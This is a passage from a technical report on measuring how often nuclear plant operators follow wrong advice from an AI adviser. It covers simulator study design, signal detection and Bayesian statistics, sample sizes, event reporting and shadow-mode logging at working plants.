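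The spacecraft experiment shows how much a single failure of an aid can affect whether people follow its later advice. The aid gave 88 students either 5 or 20 right diagnoses and then a wrong one. Half of the students had also seen it fail once at the start. All of them were told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the early failure (20.4%) followed the final, wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). A study that gave everyone several wrong diagnoses and averaged the results would therefore mostly measure people who were already wary.

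One remedy is to give each crew a single wrong recommendation after a long run of right ones. Each crew then supplies only one observation, so the design needs many crews. The best length for the run is unclear. In one study, among students who had seen no earlier failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five right ones and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. The researchers had expected more students to follow it after the longer run, but the length of the run had no significant effect. To keep participants from guessing when the session would end, the researchers told everyone it would last five 30-minute blocks.

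Another remedy is to vary the adviser's error rate between groups. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) recommends testing how people respond to good, mediocre and poor AI performance. Suppose the adviser is wrong 30%, 10% and 5% of the time in three groups, which follow 25%, 40% and 50% of the wrong advice respectively. A straight line fitted to the log odds of following wrong advice against the logarithm of the error rate would predict that people follow about 73% of wrong advice from an adviser that is wrong 1% of the time.

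In the worked example, that prediction gives an HEP of 0.0083 at a = 0.01. Using the 25% from the least accurate adviser would give 0.0036 instead. The prediction depends on an assumed curve, but the 25% is clearly the wrong figure for a reliable adviser.

Sessions spread over months most closely resemble normal service. If a crew receives ten recommendations on each of ten visits and two of the hundred are wrong, the error rate is 2%. Watkins and colleagues note that a single session does not capture the processes that build or erode trust, and that more experience might increase both trust and complacency. Repeated visits would also allow researchers to measure any loss of unaided skill. But over several months crews change members, developers update the software, and operators talk to one another about what happened.

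The remedies suit different stages. Groups of students can each work with a different AI error rate, full crews can each receive one wrong recommendation, and a few crews can return over several months. In a PSA, the rate for a first failure suits plants whose crews have never seen the adviser go wrong, and the rate after an earlier failure suits plants whose crews have.

### One crew's session

At the full-crew stage, the session could run as follows.

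1. The researchers describe the adviser in the words the plant would use in training, as reliable but imperfect. Every crew hears the same description.
2. The crew diagnoses one rupture without the adviser, to show that it can.
3. The crew works through several scenarios with ten right recommendations. Some scenarios are routine, so that the crew does not expect a trap each time. Unaided crews run the same scenarios without advice.
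4. In the critical scenario, a tube ruptures while the radiation monitor on that generator is out of service. The crew receives the condition to which the researchers assigned it at random.
5. The simulator keeps running until the crew has isolated the right generator or reached a time limit fixed beforehand.
6. Each operator separately reports what the adviser recommended, which readings they saw and how confident they were. They then complete a trust questionnaire.
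7. The researchers explain what happened and the crew repeats the scenario.

In the spacecraft experiment, the program stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected the critical diagnosis. Students could then answer questions while their memory was fresh, but the experiment could not show whether anyone would recover from the mistake. The critical scenario should therefore continue after the decision, even though operators will remember that moment somewhat less clearly.

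### Counting reliance

Calculating the wrong-follow and correct-override rates requires separate counts for right and wrong advice. Combining the counts too early can make them useless, as the closest nuclear precedent shows.

Watkins and colleagues had 31 novices carry out two versions of an emergency procedure for a loss of all alternating current power. In each version, automation evaluated 45 steps, six of them wrongly, and participants accepted or rejected each evaluation. The researchers recorded acceptances and rejections separately for right and wrong evaluations. They also calculated "automation dependence", defined as the percentage of steps on which the participant followed the recommendation.

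For the 17 steps that involved checking an instrument or control, however, the formula adds the right evaluations a participant accepted to the wrong ones they rejected, so it measures accuracy rather than dependence. Two of the 17 evaluations were wrong, so a participant who accepted everything would score 88% for dependence, while one who rejected only the two wrong evaluations would score 100%. The formula for steps that changed the reactor's power has the same fault.

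The average accuracy figures still put an upper limit on the wrong-follow rate. Participants averaged 0.95 errors in 17 checking steps. If every error came from accepting a wrong evaluation, they accepted 47% of the wrong evaluations, so the true rate can't be higher than that. The limit for the power change steps is 27%. Both limits apply to novices using automation that was wrong about 13% of the time. Calculating the actual rates would require the separate counts.

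Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, separates two reasons why a crew might accept wrong advice. It may be unable to tell wrong advice from right, or it may be reluctant to reject any advice. Sensitivity, d′, measures the ability to tell them apart, and bias, c, measures the reluctance:

d′ = z(1 − f) − z(o)

c = −½ [z(1 − f) + z(o)]

The function z converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means crews reject right and wrong advice equally often, and a positive c means they lean towards accepting advice. If a group rejects all or none of one kind of advice, z becomes infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to each rejection count and 1 to each total.

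The invented counts below come from 400 recommendations, 5% of which were wrong.

| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 361 | 19 | 380 |
| Wrong advice | 18 | 2 | 20 |

Crews agreed with the adviser 95% of the time and responded correctly 363 times (91%), but they followed 90% of the wrong advice and rejected 5% of the right advice. Their d′ was only 0.36, meaning they could barely tell right advice from wrong, and their c was 1.46, meaning they accepted almost everything.

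Suppose that a different display leads crews to reject 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 33 of the 380 right ones. They again respond correctly 363 times, but d′ is 2.20 and f is 20%. With an unaided HEP of 0.01, the formula for P gives 0.046 for the original display and 0.011 for the new one. The overall score would be the same for both displays despite this fourfold difference in human error.

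Sensitivity and bias also help explain why the frequency of wrong advice matters. Suppose a crew has a d′ of 2 and considers following wrong advice as bad as rejecting right advice. To make as few mistakes as possible, it should follow 28% of wrong advice when 30% of recommendations are wrong, but 90% when only 1% are. If it considers following wrong advice 100 times as bad as rejecting right advice, the 90% falls to 16%. Real crews will not match these calculations exactly, but a test in which the AI is often wrong can produce a reassuringly low f even if the crew is no better at spotting wrong advice.

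### Confidence, time, gaze and trust

Researchers should compare operators' confidence with their accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, because an average over both can hide cases where operators are just as confident when wrong advice has misled them.

The analysis of detection times must include crews that never detected the error. If six of ten crews reject the wrong diagnosis after 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 minutes and the other four never do, the mean for the six is five minutes, but the median for all ten is eight. Watkins and colleagues analysed reaction times only for correct actions, which is reasonable for comparing tasks but would underestimate the probability that a crew runs out of time.

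Eye tracking shows whether an operator looked at the reading that contradicted the adviser, but not whether the operator understood it. In the spacecraft experiment, each reading appeared for ten seconds when a student clicked on it, so the researchers knew what each student had opened. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened everything they needed to reject it. Four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Researchers therefore need to ask operators what they saw as well as track their gaze. A control room study should preferably keep readings visible without clicks, because real crews can see many of them at a glance.

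Trust questionnaires are easy to use but a poor substitute for counting decisions. In the experiment by Watkins and colleagues, correlations between trust scores and the dependence measure ranged from −0.15 to 0.26, and none was significant. The flawed formula may partly explain this, and a study of 31 people could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Questionnaires do show changes over time. Students' trust in the spacecraft aid fell sharply after its first failure and recovered slowly. But asking about trust during a session might prompt operators to think about the adviser's mistakes, so full crews should answer only after the critical scenario.

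All the measures of reliance require a known right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied trust calibration too broadly, including to decisions where nobody can establish a right answer or where the goals are unclear. Identifying a ruptured generator has a known right answer, but deciding whether to depart from a procedure in an unusual accident may not. In a study of such decisions, like the one Andersen et al. reanalysed, experts should agree on acceptable actions before the first session. Where they cannot agree, researchers should describe how the crew reached its decision and exclude that decision from the wrong-follow rate.

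### Protecting the operators and the plant

The simulator and the adviser used in the study must have no connection to the plant, including through stored data. If the live version of the adviser could search the study's logs, it might retrieve an invented diagnosis and present it as a real past event.

Crews must not learn the wrong response, so the researchers should tell them the same day which recommendation was wrong and which readings contradicted it. Each crew should then repeat the simulated rupture until it isolates the correct generator without help, and nobody should return to shift before that. Crews should also agree not to discuss the critical scenario until every crew has taken part.

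The study has to be separate from licensing examinations. Combining them would be unfair, and it would distort the results because operators who feared for their licences would check every recommendation. The plant should agree in writing that nothing in the study can affect anyone's licence, pay or position, and examiners should not be in the room.

Watkins and colleagues used a consent form approved by a university ethics board and debriefed every participant. For licensed crews, the form should say that the AI adviser can be wrong, without saying when. Operators should decide individually and in private whether to take part, since colleagues and managers could pressure them.

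Confidentiality is difficult when a plant has only a few crews. Colleagues could identify a crew from a report that one crew out of five followed the wrong advice. Researchers should combine results from several plants, replace names with codes, and delete recordings once they have extracted the data. They should also agree beforehand how to handle any serious weakness they find, preferably by reporting it as a training need for all crews without naming the crew that revealed it.

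### Signs of a failed study

Some problems are visible in the design, while others appear only in the results.

- The AI was never wrong. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), it was right every time it intervened, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not study its failures.
- Most unaided crews also chose the generator named in the wrong advice. The scenario was then too hard to show what the advice did.
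- Every crew rejected the wrong advice within seconds. The error may have been too obvious, or the crews may have heard about it beforehand.
- Later crews did much better than earlier ones, which also suggests that word had spread.
- Crews did not open or read the advice. The researchers should report this separately, because an unread recommendation is different from a rejected one.
- Rejections of right advice rose sharply during the session. The crews had become suspicious, and the later trials no longer represent normal service.
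- The report gives only overall accuracy, agreement or trust, so nobody can calculate f and o.

### Deliberate errors to keep operators active

Bye tentatively suggests deliberately giving operators wrong advice outside experiments too, so that they have to stay active. He worries that people who only monitor and review will become passive and lose their skills. His proposal, which he calls a "wild idea", is to use LLMs' tendency to hallucinate to mix good and bad advice at random.

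Deliberately giving crews wrong advice in an operating plant would probably do more harm than good. Suppose an adviser is wrong 1% of the time and crews follow half of its wrong advice (f = 0.5), with the worked example's other values unchanged. The human error probability (HEP) is then 0.0060. If the plant made another 5% of the advice wrong on purpose and f fell to 0.2, the HEP would rise to 0.0134, because crews would face six times as much wrong advice. To keep the HEP from rising, f would have to fall below 0.08.

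The idea is much more promising for training, where the extra errors cannot harm the plant. Students who had already seen the spacecraft aid fail were far less likely to follow its next wrong diagnosis. The experiment lasted only a few hours, so researchers would need to retest crews weeks later to learn how long the effect lasts. A plant that adopted such training would also need to measure f again, since rates from crews without the training would no longer apply.

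## How many trials are needed and how to combine data

Measuring the wrong-follow rate takes crew time, so researchers need to know how many crews are enough. The number depends mainly on how rare the error is.

### Why rare errors resist direct measurement

If crews make no errors in n independent trials, the highest HEP compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving for n gives

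n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Showing that an HEP is below 0.1 therefore takes 29 trials without an error. It takes 299 to show that it is below 0.01, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.001. If one error occurs, the 0.01 limit requires 473 trials instead of 299. Crews that meet the limit can still fail the test. If their true HEP were 0.005, half the limit, they would complete 299 trials without an error only 22% of the time.

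No simulator programme comes close to these numbers of trials for a whole accident task. In the HuREX data that Park and colleagues describe, crews ran each scenario 5 to 12 times in three years. The four versions of the tube rupture total 37 runs, so at that rate collecting 299 would take about 24 years, and 2,995 about 240 years. Small routine tasks are much easier to measure because they recur within a run. HuREX recorded 9,572 indicator checks, an average of about 58 per run, but a crew seldom diagnoses more than one rupture per run.

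More elaborate statistical methods still need many observations. Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021), in *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability in simulator data*, estimate that their method needs a few hundred observations for human error probabilities (HEPs) between about 0.1 and 0.001. For lower HEPs, it could need more than 10,000.

### Bounding the wrong-follow rate

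Testing crews and adviser together on ordinary cases would be especially inefficient. If the adviser is wrong 1% of the time, 299 runs would include only about three wrong recommendations, and those three would provide nearly all the information about the most important failure, which is crews following wrong advice. It is more efficient to measure the adviser's error rate without crews, and then measure the wrong-follow rate in runs where the advice is always wrong at the critical moment. Eighty of these runs would include as many wrong recommendations as about 8,000 ordinary ones.

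This works because the wrong-follow rate is a conditional probability, and probably not a small one. The rates in medicine and aviation were about 15% or higher. Even if crews did far better and none of 40 followed the wrong advice, the result would show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 7%.

In a hypothetical study, 40 crews each receive two wrong recommendations and follow 12 of the 80, a rate of 15%. The exact 95% confidence interval, calculated from the binomial distribution rather than a large-sample approximation, runs from about 8% to 25%.

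Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. With the worked example's values for the other quantities, an adviser that is wrong 5% of the time breaks even at a wrong-follow rate of 17.3%. That is inside the interval, so the study would not be precise enough to determine whether the adviser helps. It would be precise enough for an adviser that is wrong 1% of the time, which breaks even at about 90%, well outside the interval.

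Researchers can work out the sample size from the gap between the rate they expect and the break-even rate. Suppose they want an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below the break-even rate of 17.3%. They would need about 145 independent trials if the true rate were 10%, but more than 1,600 if it were 15%. Running that many trials is impractical, but the result also matters less in that case, because the adviser makes little difference near the break-even rate.

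### Repeated trials with the same crew

The interval of 8% to 25% treats the 80 responses as independent, but two responses from one crew are likely to be similar. A supervisor who insists on checking the radiation monitors will probably do so both times. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

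Here m is the number of trials per crew and r is the correlation between responses from the same crew. r is 0 if a crew's first response doesn't help predict its second, and 1 if every crew responds the same way both times. With m = 2 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1.3, so the 80 trials are equivalent to about 62 independent ones and the interval widens to about 7–26%. With r = 1, they are equivalent to 40 and the interval is 6–30%.

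The study gives only a rough estimate of r. If two crews followed the wrong advice twice and eight followed it once, r would be about 0.22. If three followed it twice and six followed it once, the total would still be 12 instances, but r would be about 0.41. Because one more crew following the advice twice can nearly double the estimate, it is safer to report the interval for several values of r than to rely on the calculated one.

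Clustering also limits what researchers gain by testing the same crews more often. With r = 0.3, ten wrong recommendations for each of 40 crews produce 400 responses, equivalent to about 108 independent ones. More repetitions could not raise that above 133. Recruiting more crews avoids this limit and the wariness that builds up once a crew has noticed a mistake by the adviser. Because of that wariness, researchers should report responses to the first wrong recommendation separately from responses to the second.

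Crews from the same plant share instructors and procedures, so the formula applies to plants as well. If 40 crews from five plants gave one response each, and responses within a plant had a correlation of 0.1, the 40 responses would give only about as much information as responses from 24 independent crews.

### Starting from borrowed evidence

An analyst who already has a borrowed range for the wrong-follow rate can combine it with new crew data through Bayesian updating. The analyst expresses the earlier evidence as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the data to get a new distribution, called the posterior. For a rate, the convenient choice of prior is the beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts from earlier trials.

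A prior of Beta(2, 8) is equivalent to ten earlier trials in which crews followed wrong advice twice. Its mean is 0.2 and its 95% interval runs from 3% to 48%, so it is a weak prior. To update it, the analyst adds the 12 followed recommendations to the first number and the 68 rejected ones to the second. The result is Beta(14, 76), with a mean of 14/90, or 0.156, and an interval of about 9% to 24%. Scaling the counts down to 62 effective trials leaves the mean almost unchanged and widens the interval to about 8% to 25%.

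The Beta(2, 4) prior closely fits the range of 6% to 71% taken from the radiologists, and Beta(2, 8) is somewhat more optimistic. The table shows how much the choice of prior changes the results for the invented study and for a small pilot in which three of six crews follow the wrong advice.

| Prior | What it assumes | Prior mean | Mean after 3 of 6 | Mean after 12 of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Almost nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.154 |
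| Beta(2, 4) | The borrowed range | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.163 |
| Beta(2, 8) | Crews do better than the borrowed range | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.156 |
| Beta(2, 198) | Crews almost never follow wrong advice | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.050 |

After 80 trials, the first three priors give nearly the same answer. The last prior gives a different one because it carries as much weight as 200 earlier trials, which were never run. With that prior, the estimated rate after the pilot would still be 2%, even though half the crews had followed the wrong advice.

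An analyst can catch such a prior by calculating what it predicts before looking at the data. Under Beta(2, 198), the chance that crews would follow 12 or more of 80 wrong recommendations is about two in a million, so an analyst who saw that result should reject the prior instead of averaging it with the data. Greco and colleagues suggest treating a large shift from the prior median to the posterior median as a similar warning sign. In their tests with 50 artificial observations, the median typically moved by 24% to 36% when the prior was sound, and by 254% to 796% when the prior was ten times too low.

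Priors matter most when no errors are observed. Park and colleagues give a mean HEP of 0.0385 for diagnosis, although all 12 diagnoses in HuREX were correct. This equals 0.5/13, the mean that a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior gives after 12 successes, so the half error in the numerator comes entirely from the prior. Greco and colleagues report that an earlier HuREX analysis also added a fictitious error wherever crews had made none. For one task with 30 opportunities, that raises the mean from 0.016 to 0.048. Adding an error is a cautious choice for a PSA, but it can make unaided crews look worse than they are and an adviser look more useful.

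### Updating an HEP from an existing method

The prior can also come from an established HRA method. In *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, Groth, Smith and colleagues updated SPAR-H values with results from a Halden experiment in which four crews completed 15 runs on a training simulator of a US plant. They converted each SPAR-H HEP into a prior equivalent to half an error, with the number of trials chosen to give that HEP. For example, an HEP of 0.001 became half an error in 500 trials, or Beta(0.5, 499.5).

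One scenario was a complex tube rupture that followed a total loss of feedwater. SPAR-H's multipliers for barely adequate time, high stress, moderate complexity and poor procedures multiply to 200, which would raise the base HEP from 0.001 to 0.2. The method's correction for three or more unfavourable factors lowers that to 0.167. One of the four crews failed, and the updated mean was 0.214. But the experimenters had also set a 40-minute limit for isolating the steam generator and controlling its pressure. Three of the four crews failed by that standard, which gave a mean of 0.50, so the definition of an error affected the estimate far more than the statistics did.

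Groth and colleagues conclude that SPAR-H underestimated the risk in this scenario. The three failures in four runs under the stricter criterion support this conclusion, since an HEP of 0.167 would produce at least three failures less than 2% of the time. One failure in four runs barely supports it, because the same HEP would produce at least one about half the time.

They also argue that the runs without errors make SPAR-H more credible. In one scenario, SPAR-H gave an HEP of 0.001, no crew failed in four runs, and the mean moved from 0.001 to 0.00099. Four successes are compatible with any HEP up to 53%, so they neither confirm nor contradict the method. The prior was too tight for four runs to change it much. They acknowledge that priors of this type are hard to update with sparse data when the HEP is low, and recommend comparing them with other priors.

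These calculations pool all crews as if they shared one HEP. Greco and colleagues instead model each version of a task as having its own HEP, with each crew's HEP varying around it, and use the data to estimate the spread as well as the average. They tested the model on artificial data in which 90% of crews had HEPs between 2.5% and 10%. Simple pooling gave a range of 3.2% to 8.3% from 200 observations and 4.6% to 7.1% from 1,000. The range narrowed because more data made the estimate of the average more precise, which hid the differences between crews. The new model's range was too wide, at 0.3% to 14% after 200 observations and 1.1% to 14% after 1,000.

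The difference matters for estimates specific to one plant's crews. Greco and colleagues started with the 200 observations and added ten crews from one plant; two of the ten failed. The pooled estimate stayed at about 0.06, while the estimate that allowed for variation rose to 0.093, nearer the plant's own 0.2. A plant with unusual training or displays would need the second approach to estimate its wrong-follow rate.

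Their model still needs the correction for repeated trials, because it assumes that a crew that does badly on one task is no more likely to do badly on another. A study with two recommendations per crew would need an extra term for the crew.

Other published methods combine more kinds of evidence. *Exploration of methods for using SACADA data to estimate HEPs* (Groth, Smith and Moradi, 2018) combines Bayesian statistics with Bayesian networks. *A Bayesian two-stage approach to integrate simulator data and expert judgment* (Greco, Podofillini and Dang, 2023) adds expert judgement and a link to plant-specific evidence. Either approach could use data on AI advice once somebody has counted the responses.

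### When hard cases defeat both the AI and the crew

Multiplying the adviser's average error rate (a) by the average wrong-follow rate (f) can understate how often crews follow wrong advice, as the earlier figures for three plant states showed. A simpler case with two classes shows why this happens and how to design a study that accounts for it.

| Class | Share of cases | Advice wrong (a) | Wrong-follow rate (f) | Share × a × f |
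|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0120 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.0129 |

Crews follow wrong advice in 1.29% of cases. Multiplying the two averages, 0.029 and 0.15, gives 0.0044, about a third of the true rate. The difference is the covariance of a and f, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

average of (a × f) = average a × average f + covariance

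For two classes, the covariance of a and f is the product of the two classes' shares, the difference in a between the classes, and the difference in f. Here it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.00855. Adding this to the product of the averages gives 0.00435 + 0.00855 = 0.0129. If either rate were the same in both classes, the covariance would be zero and multiplying the averages would give the correct result.

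The invented study of 40 crews could have this problem. If 72 of its 80 wrong recommendations concerned easy cases and 8 concerned hard ones, crews would follow about 7 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones, or 15% overall. That average would be accurate for the study's mix of cases. But 69% of the adviser's errors in service occur in hard cases, so crews there would follow about 44% of its wrong advice.

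This problem is older than language models. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled a person who looks for cancer on X-ray films with a computer's help. They focused on the correlation between human and machine failures, and noted that most approaches to human reliability did not. Most of the HRA methods that Baweja and colleagues reviewed have a similar weakness. They treat performance influencing factors as independent, although all but one of the developers who commented thought the factors probably affect one another.

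The remedy is again to multiply a by f within each class before averaging. Researchers should also choose how many trials to run in each class instead of copying the plant's mix. If a is already known, running 72 easy trials and 8 hard ones gives an estimate of the 0.0129 with a standard error of 0.0035. Running 17 easy trials and 63 hard ones reduces the standard error to 0.0014, which would take about six times as many trials with the first split. An even split gives 0.0016, so the exact proportions matter little as long as the hard class has many trials.

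Researchers have to define the classes before the study, using features that do not depend on the outcome, such as whether the radiation monitor works. "Cases the AI got wrong" cannot be a class because nobody can identify those cases in advance. A class can also be too broad. Suppose half of the hard cases have a = 0.35 and f = 0.9, and the other half have a = 0.05 and f = 0.3. The class averages are still 0.2 and 0.6, but crews follow wrong advice in 16.5% of hard cases instead of the 12% implied by the averages.

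Narrower classes would solve this but leave fewer trials in each. A better solution is to draw errors at random within each class from those the adviser made in testing, as suggested earlier, rather than have an experimenter invent them. The cases the adviser gets wrong most often then appear most often in the study, so the measured f is weighted correctly without further classes.

### Choosing the next study

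An analyst with several uncertain quantities and money for one study can decide which one to study by varying each across its plausible range while holding the others at their best estimates. The example below uses the event tree formula for an adviser that was wrong in 4 of 200 simulated cases, or 2%. The range for a is the exact interval from that test, the range for f is the borrowed one, and the other two ranges are invented. At the best estimates, the HEP is 0.0071 with the adviser and 0.01 without it.

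| Quantity | Best estimate | Plausible range | HEP with the adviser | Could the adviser do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice (a) | 0.02 | 0.005–0.05 | 0.0025–0.0163 | Yes, at the high end |
| Wrong-follow rate (f) | 0.3 | 0.06–0.71 | 0.0024–0.0152 | Yes, at the high end |
| Correct-override rate (o) | 0.1 | 0.02–0.3 | 0.0063–0.0091 | No |
| Unaided HEP (h) | 0.01 | 0.003–0.03 | 0.0063–0.0094 | Yes, at the low end |

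As in the original worked example, a and f matter most and about equally, and a is cheaper to measure. If engineers ran 800 more simulated cases and the adviser were wrong in 20 of all 1,000, the interval for a would narrow to 1.2–3.1%. Uncertainty in a would then move the HEP only between about 0.005 and 0.010, and the wrong-follow rate would clearly be the largest remaining uncertainty. The automated test should therefore come before the crew study.

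The last row shows that the choice of which estimate to improve also depends on how the result will be used. The unaided HEP, h, barely affects the HEP with the adviser, but it is the baseline for judging whether the adviser helps. If crews alone fail only 0.3% of the time, the adviser more than doubles their error rate. A plant deciding whether to install the adviser therefore needs a better estimate of h, while one that has already installed it and only has to update its PSA can leave h until later. Reanalysing existing recordings, such as the Korean tube rupture runs with failed radiation detectors, would be a cheap way to start improving the estimate.

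A wide range does not justify a study if the result would not change any decision. With a at 2% and the other values as above, the adviser does harm if f exceeds about 45%. Under the Beta(2, 4) prior, which fits the borrowed range, a plant that installed the adviser now would have a 26% chance of making its crews less reliable. If a study then found that crews followed 12 of 80 wrong recommendations, the probability of harm would become negligible. For an adviser that is wrong only 1% of the time, that probability is already about one in 2,000, and a plant would do better to use the crew time for something else.

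Varying one quantity at a time has the same weakness as multiplying averages, because a and f are likely to be high in the same cases. With both at the top of their ranges, the HEP would be 0.037, more than twice the highest value in the table. The analyst should therefore repeat the exercise for each difficulty class. In the two-class example, hard cases are a tenth of the total but produce 93% of the wrong advice that crews follow, so the first available crews should spend most of their time on hard cases.

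## Collecting data from working plants without adding risk

Most simulator studies last a few hours or days, whereas a working plant could provide months of data from the same people. Its records could show whether staff check an AI system less after six months of good advice, and how they respond when a recommendation arrives during a shift handover or a maintenance outage. The records could also show whether people who rarely diagnose faults unaided get worse at it.

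Suppose engineers classify 1,000 defect reports unaided before the plant introduces AI and get 20 wrong. After a year of using the AI, they classify another 1,000 of similar difficulty unaided and get 35 wrong. The error rate has risen by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.9, which would suggest that skill had declined but give only a rough estimate of how much. For control room crews, simulator training records like those in HuREX and SACADA could provide the baseline.

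### What event reports leave out

US plants report serious events to the NRC in licensee event reports, which the federal rule in eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires within 60 days of discovering the event. The report must give the cause of each personnel error, if known, and discuss the circumstances of each root cause related to human performance. As of 16 July 2026, the rule had no item for AI involvement. It requires the manufacturer and model number of each failed component, but an AI adviser that gave wrong advice while running normally is arguably not a failed component. The item on human performance is almost identical in eCFR's text of Part 53, a newer set of reactor licensing rules.

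NRC's *Coding Scheme for Human Factors* sorts the human performance problems in event and inspection reports into categories last updated in 2006, and none of its codes covers AI or decision aids. If an operator followed wrong advice from an AI, the error could be coded as poor self-checking, a weak questioning attitude or an inadequate interface. A plant can still mention AI in the report's narrative, but cases identified only there are hard to find later.

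Staff report smaller problems by filing condition reports in the plant's corrective action programme, and others decide how serious each problem is and who should fix it. Entries range from a cracked sidewalk to potentially unsafe operating conditions, according to NEI's *CAP Intelligent Advisor*. Jensen Hughes' *Using Machine Learning to Mitigate Risk in Nuclear Power Plants* estimates that one plant can produce 10,000 to 20,000 condition reports a year.

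Plants use different software and terms for these records. EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), which Nuclearn wrote under contract, recommends that plants flag every record software has processed. That flag is the nearest thing to a field for recording AI involvement, but it shows how the plant handled the report, not whether AI advice contributed to the problem the report describes.

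Even with an AI field, both kinds of record would count failures but not the opportunities for failure. Suppose an adviser makes 2,000 recommendations in a year, of which 40 are wrong. Staff follow eight of the 40, and two of those eight cause a problem that someone reports. Staff therefore followed 20% of the wrong recommendations, but an analyst who has only the two reports cannot calculate that rate.

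Adding a question such as "Did anyone see AI output during this task?" to every condition report would take little effort and would help investigators find cases, but it would not show how many opportunities for error there were. A better event database would not show this either. *Human Event Repository and Analysis (HERA)* (Hallbert, Whaley and colleagues, 2007) describes one such database, developed for the NRC to collect human performance information from plants. Wrong advice that somebody rejects usually causes no event, so the plant has to log ordinary use as well.

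### The minimum log entry

The table shows the fields each log entry needs, with an invented example in which an engineer investigates an alarm on a cooling water pump.

| Field | Example | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2, with the prompt and search settings of 4 May | To link the entry to the right error rate |
| Input | Pump readings up to 14:05 and the engineer's question as typed | To rerun the case and see what evidence was available |
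| Advice | "Worn bearing", with the full explanation | To judge whether the advice was right |
| Person's judgement before seeing the advice | Faulty vibration sensor | To separate people the AI misled from those who were already wrong |
| Final decision | Worn bearing, pump inspection ordered | To count followed and rejected advice |
| Time | Advice shown at 14:06, decision at 14:09 | To measure delays and detection times |
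| Later-established truth | Faulty vibration sensor, found two days later | To mark the advice and both judgements right or wrong |

The engineer in this example was right at first, then followed wrong advice. Without the fourth field, the entry would look the same as one for an engineer who had suspected the bearing from the start.

EPRI's list of what to record covers the model, its settings, the input data, the possible labels and the confidence threshold for each decision. This is enough to reconstruct what the software did, but it leaves out the person's judgement before seeing the advice. As in the simulator study, recording that judgement first may change how people treat the advice, so a plant could require it for a random tenth of cases. The log also needs an entry whenever the software should have given advice but did not.

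The last field is the hardest to fill because plants investigate some decisions more than others. If an engineer orders an inspection, someone will find out whether the bearing was worn, but if the engineer dismisses the alarm, perhaps nobody will look. The plant should therefore investigate a random sample of the cases it would otherwise close.

### Shadow mode

The safest way to begin is shadow mode, in which the AI runs on real plant data and the plant records its output without showing it to the people doing the work. A one-way link should carry the data to the AI, so that the AI cannot send anything back to plant systems.

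Shadow mode measures how often the AI's advice is wrong when sensors drift, equipment is out for maintenance and records are incomplete. It cannot measure the wrong-follow rate, because nobody sees the advice. But if staff record their own diagnoses as usual, it can show whether people and the AI fail on the same cases. Suppose that in 1,000 equipment alarms the AI misdiagnoses 50 and the engineers misdiagnose 40. If their errors were independent, both would misdiagnose the same alarm about twice. If this happens 15 times instead, the engineers' unaided error rate is 30% on the cases the AI gets wrong, compared with 4% overall. When engineers reject wrong advice, their own diagnoses can therefore be expected to be wrong about 30% of the time, and possibly more often.

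Accidents are too rare for shadow mode to show how well an adviser diagnoses them. At the worked example's invented rate of one tube rupture in 500 reactor-years, all 94 US reactors together would have one about every five years. Shadow mode can measure how often the adviser falsely reports a rupture, but only slowly. If ten reactors ran the adviser for a year without a false report, the true rate of false reports could still be as high as 0.3 per reactor-year, or 150 times the rate of real ruptures.

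Hiding the output creates its own safety problem, because the AI may detect a fault that staff have missed. An engineer who is not on shift should read the output every day and file a condition report about anything credible. The plant should stop the trial if the software interferes with another system or if staff start looking at the hidden output. If the error rate is much higher than in simulator tests, the plant should find out why before showing the advice to staff.

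EPRI recommends introducing automation in five steps: agreeing on data and goals, testing on past records, making recommendations to staff, automating some records, and automating fully. Staff see the AI's suggestions right after the tests on past records, so a plant that followed these steps without adding shadow mode would lose its chance to compare the AI with unaided staff on live cases.

### Engineering work with independent review

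Plants already use AI in engineering work away from the control room, so this is the easiest place to start measuring how people respond to it. Published results mostly concern time saved:

- The plant operator Vistra tested a model trained on 1.4 million nuclear documents and estimated savings of 10% to 60%, according to slides in Idaho National Laboratory's *Enhancing Economic Competitiveness* (2025).
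- A US Department of Energy team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day instead of four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*.
- At Ringhals 3 in Sweden, AI cut the effort of reviewing ultrasonic inspection data by up to 95%, as Energy Central reports.

None of these figures measures how often engineers accepted a wrong output. Such errors can contribute to operating events. *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2001), a study for the NRC, lists inadequate engineering evaluations and poorly prepared work packages among the latent errors (those that stay hidden until something else goes wrong) behind these events. A plant collecting data on AI-assisted engineering should therefore keep its independent review, with the reviewer forming a view first,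 as Stein proposes.

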